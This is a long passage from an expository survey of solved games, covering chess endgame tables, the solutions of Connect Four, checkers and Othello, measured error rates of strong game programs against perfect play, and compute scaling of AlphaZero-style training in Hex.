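The longest forced wins are further from human play. Haworth (2013), in *Chess Endgame Records*, lists record distances to mate, given here in moves.

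| Pieces | Longest forced mate | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 moves | King and pawn against king |
| 4 | 43 moves | King and pawn against king and rook |
| 5 | 127 moves | King and two pawns against king and pawn |
| 6 | 262 moves | King, rook and knight against king and two knights |
| 7 | 549 moves | King, queen and pawn against king, rook, bishop and knight |

*Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) gives the six-piece record as 243 moves, because it counts only up to the winning capture. In the seven-piece record, White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves. The difficult part begins there, and it takes another 517 moves to reach a winning capture.

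The records had roughly doubled with each added piece, so many people expected eight pieces to yield a win of a thousand moves or more. Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases* quotes Bourzutschky's 2021 report, which gave the longest win found so far as 400 moves to a capture. Bourzutschky was "quite confident" that the endings still to be computed would not beat it, and suggested that captures come sooner on a fuller board, shortening the wins. A year later the record was 584 moves, still well short of a thousand but far above what he had expected from partial data.

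In *1. L. Stiller, 1991*, the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé thinks that a grandmaster would handle such a won ending no better than a beginner. He contrasts these endings with drawn positions in which almost any sensible move is perfect, so that two weak club players can produce a long series of perfect moves without effort. How hard it is to play perfectly therefore varies enormously between positions of the same game. A program can play a win correctly without evaluating the position as won. In one eight-piece position from ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, a strong program chose the best move while rating the winning side only slightly better.

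In Nim, a short calculation with binary numbers replaces the table. King and rook against king also has a short method, which is to confine the black king, drive it to the edge, and give mate there. Nobody has found anything comparable for the 517-move win. Roycroft mentioned in 1983 that researchers were trying to extract compact "expert systems" from endgame tables, which would play as well without the data. Someone may still find a simple rule. For now, the table is the only known account of perfect play in these endings, and a person can verify each move in it without being able to explain why it is better than the others.

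## Complete solutions: Connect Four, checkers and Othello

A table of every chess position is infeasible, but a weak solution of a game can omit most positions because it needs only one good move for each turn of the player following it. This saved enough work to make proofs possible for checkers and Othello. Connect Four is small enough that a desktop computer has now evaluated every position.

### Connect Four

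Connect Four players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell of its column, and the first player to line up four discs wins. A player with three discs in a line and an empty fourth cell has a threat, but can complete the line only once the cell below is full. Neither player wants to fill that cell and let the other play above it, so many games depend on who runs out of other moves first.

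Suppose the first player has a threat in the third row of one column, counting from the bottom. Once the other six columns are full and this column holds one disc, 37 discs have been played and it is the second player's turn. The only playable cell is directly below the threat, so the second player must fill it, and the first player wins on the next move.

The second player can defend against most other lines simply by playing directly above each of the first player's discs. Each column has an even number of cells, so this is always possible, and it gives the second player every cell in the second, fourth and sixth rows. The first player can then complete only horizontal lines in the odd rows.

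The first player can force a win in Connect Four by starting in the central column. According to Tromp's *John's Connect Four Playground*, James D. Allen announced the first solution in an internet newsgroup on 1 October 1988, and Victor Allis announced an independent one 15 days later. Allis had turned arguments about the game into rules that a program could check. When a compatible set of rules covered every line of four the opponent might still complete, this proved that the opponent could not win, and the program did not have to search that position further.

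Tromp then computed the value of every position after eight plies, which took about 40,000 hours on the workstations of CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam. An ordinary search from any later position finishes in seconds, so the database amounts to a strong solution. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connect-4* (1995) contains the 67,557 eight-ply positions in which nobody has won yet and the next move isn't forced.

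The outcome under optimal play follows no obvious pattern across board sizes. Among boards six cells high and four to nine wide, the first player wins only on the standard board, which is seven wide. Boards four and five wide are draws, and the second player wins on boards six, eight and nine wide. Tromp's result for nine columns required about 2 × 10¹³ positions and 2,000 hours of computation in 2005.

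### Binary decision diagrams

In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) produced a table that gives the value of every position directly. He used binary decision diagrams, which store sets of positions instead of individual ones.

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, asked in a fixed order, that ends in "true" or "false" depending on whether something belongs to a set. Whenever two parts of the flowchart would continue identically, they merge. For example, a list of all rows of 40 coins with an odd number of heads would have about 550 billion entries. The diagram only has to track whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, so it needs one question for the first coin and two for each later coin, or 79 in all.

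Sets of Connect Four positions are less regular, but they have enough in common for this to work. Böck's program first builds the set of positions reachable after each ply from 1 to 42. It then works backward by retrograde analysis, processing whole sets at a time. For example, in one operation it finds all positions with a move to a position that is lost for the opponent and marks them as won.

Böck's computation took 47 hours on a single core of a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory, and the table takes up 89.6 GB. In 2014, Stefan Edelkamp, Peter Kissmann and a colleague had estimated that a mixture of diagrams and ordinary enumeration would take 93 days on a machine with 192 GB. Böck's computation was nearly fifty times faster than that estimate, but the estimate was for a different method on older hardware.

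Part of the improvement came from encoding positions differently. The usual encoding has two bits per cell, one for each player's disc, and one bit for whose turn it is, which makes 85. Böck adds a spare row and uses one bit per cell. In each column, the highest 1 marks the lowest free cell and the bits below it give the colours of the discs, so 50 bits are enough. On the same machine, this cut the time to count all positions from 3 hours 34 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. It mattered more for the solution itself, because 128 GB of memory was too little with the usual encoding. The advantage disappears on boards with many rows.

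Connect Four has 4,531,985,219,092 positions that can occur in play, or about 4.5 × 10¹². Edelkamp and Kissmann first obtained this number in 2008, and both Tromp and Böck confirmed it. Older publications give 10¹⁴, from a simpler count. A column can hold zero to six discs of two colours, which allows 127 arrangements, so seven columns allow 127⁷, or about 5 × 10¹⁴. Only about 7 × 10¹³ of these have the right number of discs of each colour, which rounds to 10¹⁴. Most of those positions cannot occur, because the game would have ended earlier when a player completed a line.

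### Checkers

In checkers, each player starts with twelve pieces on an 8×8 board. Pieces move diagonally forward and capture by jumping, which is compulsory whenever possible. A piece that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to place the pieces, including many that no game could produce. The University of Alberta (2007), announcing the solution, described checkers as more than a million times bigger than Connect Four. Using the exact count of Connect Four positions, the factor is about a hundred million.

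The solution grew out of Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer and his team began in 1989. In 1992 it narrowly lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness, and by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player. The proof that neither side can force a win took another eleven years.

The checkers proof works from both ends of the game. Working backward, the team computed the value of all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with up to ten pieces. The tables record only whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw, and compress to 237 GB, or about 0.05 bits per position. They cover less than one ten-millionth of the game's positions, but most lines of play soon reach them because captures are compulsory. According to the University of Alberta's *Endgame Databases*, such tables had already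 been pivotal to Chinook's success as a player, while chess tables had not yet had much effect on tournament play.

A program had to search forward to connect the starting position to the endgame tables. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues report in *Solving Checkers* that neither alpha-beta nor proof-number search was effective alone, so they combined the two.

Proof-number search, which Allis and two colleagues invented for such tasks, always works on the part of the tree that looks easiest to finish. Each position has a proof number, the smallest number of unexplored positions the program must still settle to complete the proof. Suppose the program is trying to prove that White can win, and White has two moves. After the first, Black has three replies, and White needs an answer to all of them, so the proof number is 3. After the second, Black has only one legal reply, a compulsory capture,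 so the number is 1. White needs only one winning move, so the program examines the second, which has the smaller number. If every continuation there leaves Black at least five replies, the second move's number rises to at least 5 and the search switches to the first. A disproof number similarly measures the work needed to show that White cannot win.

A managing program kept the upper part of the tree on disk and sent positions from it to other computers. In the 2005 version, each computer first ran Chinook's ordinary search for 25 seconds. If the position looked close enough to matter, the computer then ran a memory-saving form of proof-number search for up to 100 seconds to try to determine its value.

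### From almost certain to proven

To avoid wasting time on hopeless positions, the managing program at first treated any large advantage as a win, with the threshold set at 125 points and an ordinary piece worth 100. Once the proof was complete under that assumption, the program raised the threshold by five points and filled in whatever was now missing. It repeated this until the proof no longer depended on the assumption.

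Schaeffer and colleagues first tried the method on the White Doctor, an opening in which Black starts at a serious disadvantage. The provisional proof took one month. Replacing its assumptions with proofs and checking for errors took most of the following year, even though experts would consider many of the remaining positions already decided. The losing side could always postpone reaching the tables by making terrible moves, such as giving away pieces, and the program had to follow every such line to its end.

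In Othello, too, much of the computation went into positions that one side was clearly winning. This is one reason why proving a game's result can take far more computation than playing it well.

Human analysts had worked on the White Doctor, a checkers opening, for 75 years before it was proved to be a draw. The proof contradicted none of the 428 positions that a standard book gives for the opening, though it did not cover some of them and gave only a bound for others. This is still a better record than the chess authorities had with two bishops against a knight.

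### The finished proof and its possible errors

The team completed the proof in April 2007 by solving 19 three-ply openings. The stored tree has about 10⁷ positions, each backed by a search of about 10⁷ more, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴, or one five-millionth of all positions. A complete table would have needed about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, and a pure alpha-beta search would have examined about 10²¹ positions under very optimistic assumptions.

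The result is a weak solution. Its strategy never loses, with either colour and against any opponent, but the program did not have to evaluate positions that the strategy avoids. Where showing a draw was enough, the program also did not have to check for a win.

A computation this long can go wrong in many ways. In August 2004 the team thought the White Doctor proof was finished, but an inspection found that it left out some trivial positions in which one side was ahead by seven or more pieces. Correcting this took until January 2005. Repetition could also cause errors. A repeated position counts as a draw, so the result stored for a position can depend on the moves that led to it and be wrong when the game gets there another way. Two members of the team developed a method to prevent this.

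The team also rechecked many of the results with a second solver. Ed Gilbert, who wrote a rival checkers program, independently confirmed the tables for nine pieces and, by 2005, 30% of those for ten. Schaeffer's team argued that a single error 40 plies from the start would almost certainly not change the final result, because other moves would usually preserve it. This argument is reasonable for isolated hardware faults but less so for a programming mistake, which could affect many positions in the same way. The independent programs protect better against such mistakes.

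### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap at least one line of opposing discs, which then change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Programs had surpassed the best human players by 1997, when Logistello beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami in all six games of a match. Twenty-six years later, Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that the game is a draw.

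An Othello board gains one disc with every move and never loses any, so a game lasts at most 60 moves and cannot repeat a position. This makes the end of the game relatively easy to search. Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023) describes a program from the 1980s that played the last 14 moves perfectly on an IBM PC. Takizawa used Edax, a strong free Othello program, to solve positions with 36 empty squares, but still had to find out which of these positions the proof needed.

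Takizawa began with all 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and a legal move, counting mirror images and rotations as one. Edax evaluated each for ten seconds and spent longer on the close ones. He used these estimates to select 2,587 positions and predict a value for each. If all the predictions were correct, the starting position had to be a draw.

To check the predictions, another program followed the game from each of these positions down to 36 empty squares, and Edax solved the resulting endgames exactly. Whenever a result contradicted an estimate, the program recorded the result and worked out which other endgames it now needed, continuing until it needed no more. Yamana (山名, 2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, a Japanese account of the proof, infers that the game was divided this way because Edax can solve the last 36 moves exactly and estimates positions near the start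 very accurately, but its estimates in between are less reliable.

All 2,587 predictions proved correct. This is good evidence that a strong program's judgement can be very reliable without a proof. However, Takizawa chose positions that would make the proof small, and for many of them it was enough to predict which side would at least draw.

The proof required solving 1.5 billion endgames, for which Edax examined 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, about a billion per endgame. At the reported speed of 12 million positions per second per gigahertz, a single 3 GHz core would take about half a minute for an average endgame and some 1,300 years for all of them. Takizawa ran the calculation on a supercomputer owned by his employer, the Japanese company Preferred Networks, which lets its staff spend a fifth of their time on their own projects.

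The solution only just qualifies as a weak one. While more than 36 squares are empty, the perfect player looks up its moves. After that it relies on Edax, which can take a long time in difficult positions.

Most of the calculation ran on machines with error-correcting memory, and Takizawa published his programs and raw results. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023), one participant questioned whether his changes to Edax might cause it to overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, inspected and approved the changes. He explained that they affect only the order and speed of the search, and that Edax turns off its risky shortcuts when it solves an endgame exactly.

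Delorme reviewed the code but did not repeat the calculation, and Yamana noted in late 2023 that nobody else had repeated it. A single core could check 30,000 endgames chosen at random in about ten days. If one endgame in 10,000 had the wrong value, this test would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But only a full recomputation or a formal check could rule out a rare error.

### Three solutions compared

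| | Connect Four | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 4.5 × 10¹² (exact) | 5 × 10²⁰ (many unreachable) | about 10²⁸ (estimate) |
| Positions examined | all, as sets | about 10¹⁴, plus 3.9 × 10¹³ in tables | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years | 1988 (first solution), 2025 (complete table) | 1989–2007, with a pause | 2023 |
| Hardware | one desktop core for 47 hours (2025) | 50 computers on average in the last year, over 200 processors at the peak in 1992 | a company supercomputer, roughly 1,300 core-years |
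| Level of solution | strong | weak | weak |

Takizawa later used one workstation to compare the levels of solution for a smaller game, Othello on a 6×6 board. The weak solution required 1.3 billion positions. The semi-strong solution, which also covers correct replies to an opponent's blunders, required 43 billion. A strong solution exceeded the machine's storage, as there were already 4.5 trillion reachable positions with up to 25 of the 36 discs on the board.

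These counts leave out auxiliary searches for promising moves, so they understate the total work. Only 97 million of the 43 billion positions are needed to play from the finished semi-strong solution, and the rest serve to verify it.

### Cheaper hardware and better algorithms

The checkers tables show most clearly how much hardware improved. Schaeffer's team finished the eight-piece set in 1996 after seven years, and stopped because the full game was still too hard to solve. When they resumed in 2001, they recomputed the same set in a month.

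Measured from 1989, when the team started with far weaker machines, to 2001, an 84-fold improvement amounts to a doubling about every 22 months. Measured from 1996, it would mean a doubling every nine months, much faster than computers improved at the time. Larger memories probably also helped, but nobody reran the old program on the new machines to separate the causes.

Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* describes dozens of computers working night and day for 18 years, which overstates the computation because the project paused for part of that time. In the later years, disk access limited the work more than processor speed did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their solvers spent most of their time reading the tables from disk and rarely used more than 10% of the processor. They could add only computers with 300 GB of free local disk space, because reading the tables over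 a network was too slow. Trice later computed all endings with four pieces on each side in about a month on one core of a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, using a simple method that he knew to be slow (*Checkers Is Strongly-Solved for 8-pieces*).

Allis needed his rules for Connect Four in 1988 because an exhaustive search required too much computation, but faster hardware has since made some of that ingenuity unnecessary. Böck's basic alpha-beta search, without any table, now confirms in 128 seconds that the first player wins, and that the win takes 41 plies on a board with 42 cells. Using his finished table, he also evaluated all positions after eight plies in 83 core-hours. Including the 47 hours for the table, the total was 130 hours, about 1/300 of the computing time Tromp's database took on the workstations of the early 1990s. Hardware accounts for only part of that difference,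 because the methods had changed too.

Algorithms contributed most to checkers. The proof's forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions, while a pure alpha-beta search would have needed 10²¹. Computers that double in speed every two years would take 46 years to make up that factor of ten million.

The evidence for Othello is more mixed. With about ten moves per position and 58 moves per game, an alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would end in about 10²⁹ positions if it did not detect positions it had already searched. Takizawa's programs examined about a hundred billion times fewer. He credits the configuration of the search, but did not measure how much each technique saved. The hardware was also essential. Fifty 3 GHz cores, roughly what the checkers team had in 2007, would have needed about 27 years for the same search, even if they had run Edax as efficiently as modern processors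 do.

### Which games researchers solve

Researchers choose games that look solvable, and failed attempts usually leave no published record, so these three games are not a random sample. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish the number of positions in a game from the difficulty of choosing good moves. By their account, every game solved before checkers was low on at least one of these measures. Checkers has compulsory captures and Othello has a fixed limit on its length, while chess has neither. Even the checkers team stopped work for about five years and resumed only when a solution seemed feasible.

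This makes extrapolating from solved games to chess risky. In both checkers and Othello, the number of positions examined was very roughly the total number raised to the power of two-thirds. If the same held for chess, with its 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ positions, a weak solution would require examining between 10²⁷ and 10³³ positions. At the speed of the Othello search, even the lower figure would take nearly a trillion core-years. Two games can't establish a law, and because researchers picked them for their favourable structure, chess may well require examining more positions than this. A new theoretical idea could also greatly reduce the number. Takizawa thinks that chess may be the next great game to be weakly solved, but that faster computers alone might not be enough.

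The selection also affects any estimate of how close strong programs come to perfect play. The checkers and Othello proofs both depended on programs that already judged positions well, because poor estimates would have misdirected the search. Experts in both games had expected a draw long before the proofs. Solved games are therefore likely to be ones where good play was already close to perfect, and the gap may be larger in unsolved games.

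## Counting the mistakes of strong programs against known solutions

Researchers have compared known solutions with the moves of leading chess and Go programs and of two champions at awari, an African board game. The best chess results were one mistake in hundreds of thousands of positions, while the awari champions chose a wrong move more than one time in eight.

### Leela Chess Zero with three and four pieces

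Haque and colleagues made the most thorough count. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a free program that follows AlphaZero's design and is trained with volunteers' computing time. Leela had to choose one move in every position of nine endings, three with three pieces and six with four, except where the position was already lost or all moves had the same result. The researchers compared a weak network (rated 1717), taken after 60 updates from random play, with the strongest network of the same series up to May 2021 (rated 3062). The ratings are based on games between versions of Leela.

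With 400 simulations per move, the strong network made no mistakes in the 54,031 three-piece positions. Its raw policy made five, all in endings with king and pawn against king. The table gives the number of mistakes in four-piece endings, with the two kings omitted from each ending's name.

| Ending | Positions | Raw policy | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
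| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| All six, strong network | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |
| All six, weak network | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 115,659 | 79,991 |

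The strong network's raw policy, used without search, made a mistake in about one in 430 positions. With 1,600 simulations, it made one in 232,000. Raising the search budget from 400 to 1,600 simulations cut the strong network's mistakes by a factor of eight, but the weak network's only by a factor of two. Even with 1,600 simulations, the weak network made more mistakes than the strong one did without search. A search of this size could not make up for the weak network's lack of training, although Jones found that training and search can substitute for each other in Hex.

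Some of the published paper's separate error rates for won and drawn positions also rise with more search. Haque and colleagues give the raw counts in a longer thesis, which shows that most of these rises are misprints. For pawn against rook, the printed rates for both won and drawn positions are higher with 400 simulations than without search, which is impossible because the total number of mistakes fell from 13,227 to 196. For pawn against queen, the rate in won positions appears to increase more than sevenfold between 800 and 1,600 simulations, but the thesis indicates that the printed 10.07 should be 1.07. One small rise is real, in drawn positions with queen against queen, where the number of mistakes went from six to nine and back to six.

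### Rare positions and deep positions

To find out which positions are difficult, the researchers sorted them by "decision depth". In a won position, this is the number of plies to mate. In a drawn position, it is the number of plies to mate after the losing move that delays mate longest.

The raw policy made mistakes most often at depths that few positions share, even when mate was near. It also did badly with rare outcomes. Only 3.4% of the tested queen-against-rook positions are draws, and the raw policy misplayed 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. A likely reason is that the network saw few similar positions in training, but the researchers did not count how often each kind occurred there.

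An accident in another project supports this explanation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that an early version of a self-play chess program left the last part of very long games out of its main training data, so that noisy positions would not dominate it. The programmers also reduced the search budget for that part. The program then often failed to turn an advantage into a win before the limit on game length. Further training on the unreliable results of these unfinished games made the problem worse.

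Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that even a small search eliminated all errors below a depth of 35 plies, however rare the positions were. Some deeper errors remained, with no simple relation between depth and error rate.

One of these errors arose in a position where White has a pawn one step from promotion and Black's rook is giving check. Moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, but moving it to c3 only draws. The network gave c3 a probability of 32% and each winning move 28%. It also evaluated the position after c3 at 0.91, where 1 is a certain win, and the position after d3 at 0.85. Monte Carlo tree search scores a move by averaging the evaluations of the positions it has examined after that move, so the network's error affected the search too. The search chose a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations.

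A search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In a position with one pawn each, the raw policy rated the winning pawn move slightly higher than the alternatives, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. In the winning line, both pawns promote, and White then wins the new black queen with a series of checks. The network evaluated the early positions as close to a draw and the late ones as almost certainly won. The search reached the late positions after about 2,200 simulations and settled on the pawn move after 2,700.

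Haque also tested one harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen, using a random 1% of its positions. The raw policy made mistakes in 1.86% of them. The rate fell to 0.086% with 400 simulations and 0.028% with 1,600, or about one mistake in 3,600 positions. The rate with 1,600 simulations is about 65 times the corresponding rate with four pieces. The extra piece may not account for all of the increase, because Haque picked this ending for its difficulty. In one position the program chose correctly with up to 36 simulations, then incorrectly until it had run more than 80,000. In the ending's longest win, which takes 131 plies, it picked a winning move both with and without search.

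### Stockfish and Leela without search

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared the two programs in 17 endings, mostly without search. In the five-piece endings, White has two pieces besides the king and Black has a pawn. They tested 1% of these positions. The table shows the percentage of positions in which each program made a mistake.

| White's pieces | Stockfish, won positions | Leela, won positions | Stockfish, drawn positions | Leela, drawn positions |
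|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and rook | 0.26 | 1.14 | 0.54 | 3.44 |
| Queen and bishop | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Queen and knight | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Rook and bishop | 0.92 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Rook and knight | 1.49 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 2.19 |
| Bishop and knight | 4.34 | 3.36 | 7.50 | 3.55 |

Stockfish was more accurate than Leela in most of the five-piece endings but less accurate in most of the four-piece ones. Across all 17 endings, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela erred in 1.32% and 1.07%.

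These figures don't show which program plays endings better. Stockfish's network is small and fast because it is meant to evaluate positions inside a deep search, so a test without search takes away the program's main strength. The researchers also set both programs to an Elo rating of 2850 to make them comparable. This was the highest setting of Stockfish's strength option, which exists to make the program play below its full strength. Leela, too, seems to have been far weaker than in the earlier test. With rook against rook it made 9,150 mistakes in 2.7 million positions, compared with 252 in 2.4 million for Haque's strong network. In the four sets of positions where the researchers added a search of up to 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed.

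Some of the mistakes came in positions a human would expect to be easy. With queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish made mistakes about five times as often when White was attacking the pawn as when the pawn was safe, although human players seldom miss the chance to take a last pawn.

### Champions at awari

In awari, players move 48 stones around two rows of six pits, and whoever captures more than 24 wins. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) determined the value of all 889 billion positions in 51 hours on a computer with 144 processors, and found that the game is a draw with perfect play. They then checked the eight games that the programs Marvin and Softwari had played for the title at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Both programs already had tables for positions with up to 34 stones, so the check covered only the earlier part of each game.

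Marvin played a best move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, and each lost about a quarter of a stone per move, although observers had expected both programs to play almost perfectly. Some of the errors were opening moves that the programmers had prepared in advance. Marvin won the match by winning the last game, despite making 13 wrong moves in it.

Romein and Bal counted every move that gave up a stone, even if it didn't change who would win. This standard is stricter than the one for Leela. They estimated that either program would lose narrowly to the complete table, by about 27 stones to 21, even though the starting position is a draw.

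### Go endgame puzzles

A Go board fills up during the game, so programmers cannot build tables for its last stage as they do for chess. But the remaining contested areas are often independent, so a solver can analyse each one separately and combine the results, much as XOR combines the values of the separate parts of an impartial game. In *Analysing KataGo* (2025), Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their hardest positions were 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point, so a one-point mistake loses the game.

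A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 simulations. As the researchers doubled the search budget ten times, to 102,400 simulations, the success rate improved at first but later declined. In one problem, KataGo had not settled on the only winning move after 200,000 simulations, and it estimated White's winning chance at less than 40% after every candidate move. Husna and Müller observed that KataGo handled long corridors of similar value poorly and often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

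KataGo did much better in 126 positions taken from perfect continuations of some of the problems, where fewer points were at stake and more of the possible moves were winning. With 100 simulations, it chose correctly in 98% of them. However, in a match from 120 such positions, KataGo as White won 109 games and lost 11 to the exact solver, which won all 120 as White. A program that usually chooses correctly can still lose regularly to a perfect opponent, because a single mistake can decide the game.

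KataGo's results show that the steady improvement Haque saw in Leela is not universal. When a network cannot tell winning moves from losing ones, even a thousand times more search may not help. The results do not show how often KataGo errs in ordinary games, because the book's problems were composed to be difficult.

### How much a little looking ahead adds

In a chess position from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), one player can force mate with a capture that gives up the queen. A neural network estimated that player's winning chances at 12% and losing chances at 82%. After the capture, it estimated the winning chances at 100%. The two evaluations contradict each other, and a one-ply search would expose the error.

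Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, built programs that look only one move ahead. They trained a network to evaluate positions and had it pick the move leading to the position it rated highest, which takes at most seven evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex on a 7×7 board. They then used perfect solvers to measure its error rate and those of their own AlphaZero-style programs, which used up to 512 simulations per move. The simple program's error rate was close to that of the best AlphaZero-style versions in Connect Four and lower than all of them in Hex. In direct games against the 512-simulation version, it lost by a small margin in Connect Four and won clearly in Hex.

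A good evaluation can therefore replace much of the search in small games, but in Othello and 9×9 Go the one-ply program remained weaker than a program that searched.

A system that has a poor evaluation and doesn't search can get single moves right and still fail at the whole task. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* describes networks whose weights a language model wrote directly, without training. For king and rook against king, the network found mate in one in 84.9% of the positions that allowed it, but succeeded in only 0.57% of complete endings. For king and queen against king, the figures were 100% and 9.13%. A program that used the same evaluation and looked two plies ahead beat the network in every game.

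*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) found a similar difference when language models themselves played won positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Google's Gemini agreed with the solution's first move in 45.1% of cases but won only 22.1% when it had to play on against an active defender. If the chance of a mistake at move $t$ is $\epsilon_t$, the chance of completing $H$ moves without one is roughly

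$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}(1-\epsilon_t).$$

A player with a 5% chance of error at each move gets through 20 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. The paper treats the formula as a simplification, since mistakes are not independent and the models' wins were concentrated in particular positions. At Leela's average rate of one mistake in 232,000 positions, the chance of a mistake in 50 moves would be about 0.02%. A real endgame could be riskier, because one hard position often leads to another.

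### Correct moves that look careless

Haque's definition allows slow wins, so Leela's perfect score with three pieces doesn't prove that it would deliver mate before the fifty-move rule applies. The researchers left that question for later work.

Leela's developers ran into the practical consequences in 2018, when they first connected it to endgame tables. *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (crem, 2018) describes how Leela might have a seven-piece position with an estimated 99% chance of winning, then give away a piece. The table listed the resulting six-piece position as a win, which raised the estimate to 100% and meant that giving up the piece was not a mistake by the usual definition.

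However, this version of Leela could consult the tables only for positions directly after a capture or a pawn move. It had to play the rest of the ending without them, and the win could be very hard to find. As a result, Leela sometimes drew or lost games that it would have won without any tables. Unlike a perfect player, which can choose any winning move, a fallible player should prefer the wins that it knows how to finish, and a table of results doesn't indicate which ones those are.

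In 345 endgame positions where one move was clearly the most valuable locally, KataGo's strong network with 100 simulations also kept the win every time, but it played that move in only about 74% of them.

### Positions in tables and positions in games

A test on a complete table gives every position the same weight, however unlikely it is to occur. Many could arise only through absurd play, such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it. Games between strong players reach far fewer positions, and a larger share of those are probably close to the boundary between a win and a draw. The average error rate over a table can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real games.

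Experiments with Chomp show how large the difference can be. In this game, players take turns biting rectangular pieces out of a grid, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses. Kong and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style program with extra guidance from an exact solver. On a 10×11 board, it played 60 games against itself without a mistake, but it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. The program was what *Impartial Games* calls a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, but not an "expert", which finds the right move in any position.

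For chess, a long match gives a more direct estimate of how much endgame mistakes affect results. A participant in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Ajedrecista, 2026) reported 50,000 games between two copies of Stockfish, only one of which could use the six-piece tables. Each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the games began from openings that favoured one player. The copy without tables won 13,671 games, lost 13,853 and drew 22,476, which puts it 1.26 Elo points behind, with a margin of error of 1.46. The tables may have made no difference, and they probably added less than three points.

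If Stockfish regularly spoiled endings with six or fewer pieces, an opponent with perfect information about them should have gained more than this. Most of the errors that still hurt Stockfish's results in such games must therefore come while more pieces are on the board. But this result does not prove that Stockfish plays six-piece endings perfectly. Many games are effectively over before so few pieces remain, and looking up positions takes time the program could spend searching. Another participant pointed out that the networks' training data had included information from tables, so even the copy without tables had benefited from them indirectly.

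## Training programs up to perfect play in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

The mistakes of Leela and KataGo show how good a finished program is, but not how much more computation it would take to remove the remaining mistakes. To measure that, researchers have to train many programs with different amounts of computation and compare each with perfect play. The main experiments date from 2021 and 2022. Work from 2026 supports some of their results and limits others.

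### Two hundred programs on seven Hex boards

Hex suits such an experiment because the rules are the same on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Their neural networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies of the programs at intervals during training. On each board size, every copy played 1,024 games against every other, half with each colour, and he calculated Elo ratings from the results. The best programs also played 128 games against the perfect player MoHex and did about as well as it did, so he set that level of play to zero Elo.

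For each board, Jones then took the best rating any program reached with a given amount of training. Plotted against the logarithm of the computation, these ratings are flat at first, because programs with very little training play no better than at random. They then rise by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, and level off at zero because no program can do better than a perfect player.

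The rising parts for different boards are nearly parallel, so one formula describes them all. If $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and $n$ is the side of the board, the rating is

$$R = 510\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400,$$

except that it never exceeds 0 or falls below the level of random play, which is $570 - 270n$.

Perfect play begins at $R = 0$, where $510\log_{10} C = 430n + 4400$. For a 9×9 board, this gives $\log_{10} C = 16.2$. Each increase of one in $n$ adds 430/510, or 0.84, to $\log_{10} C$, which multiplies the computation required by about seven. An 11×11 board would therefore need nearly fifty times as much computation as a 9×9 board.

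Jones worried that cycles, which Elo ratings cannot represent, might distort the results from a large pool of players. As a check, he rated every program again using only its games against one top program. The results were noisier but had the same shape. The fitted numbers did change, and the factor per board step rose from seven to nearly ten.

| Board | Operations for perfect play, main fit | Second fit |
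|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 7.0 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10¹² |
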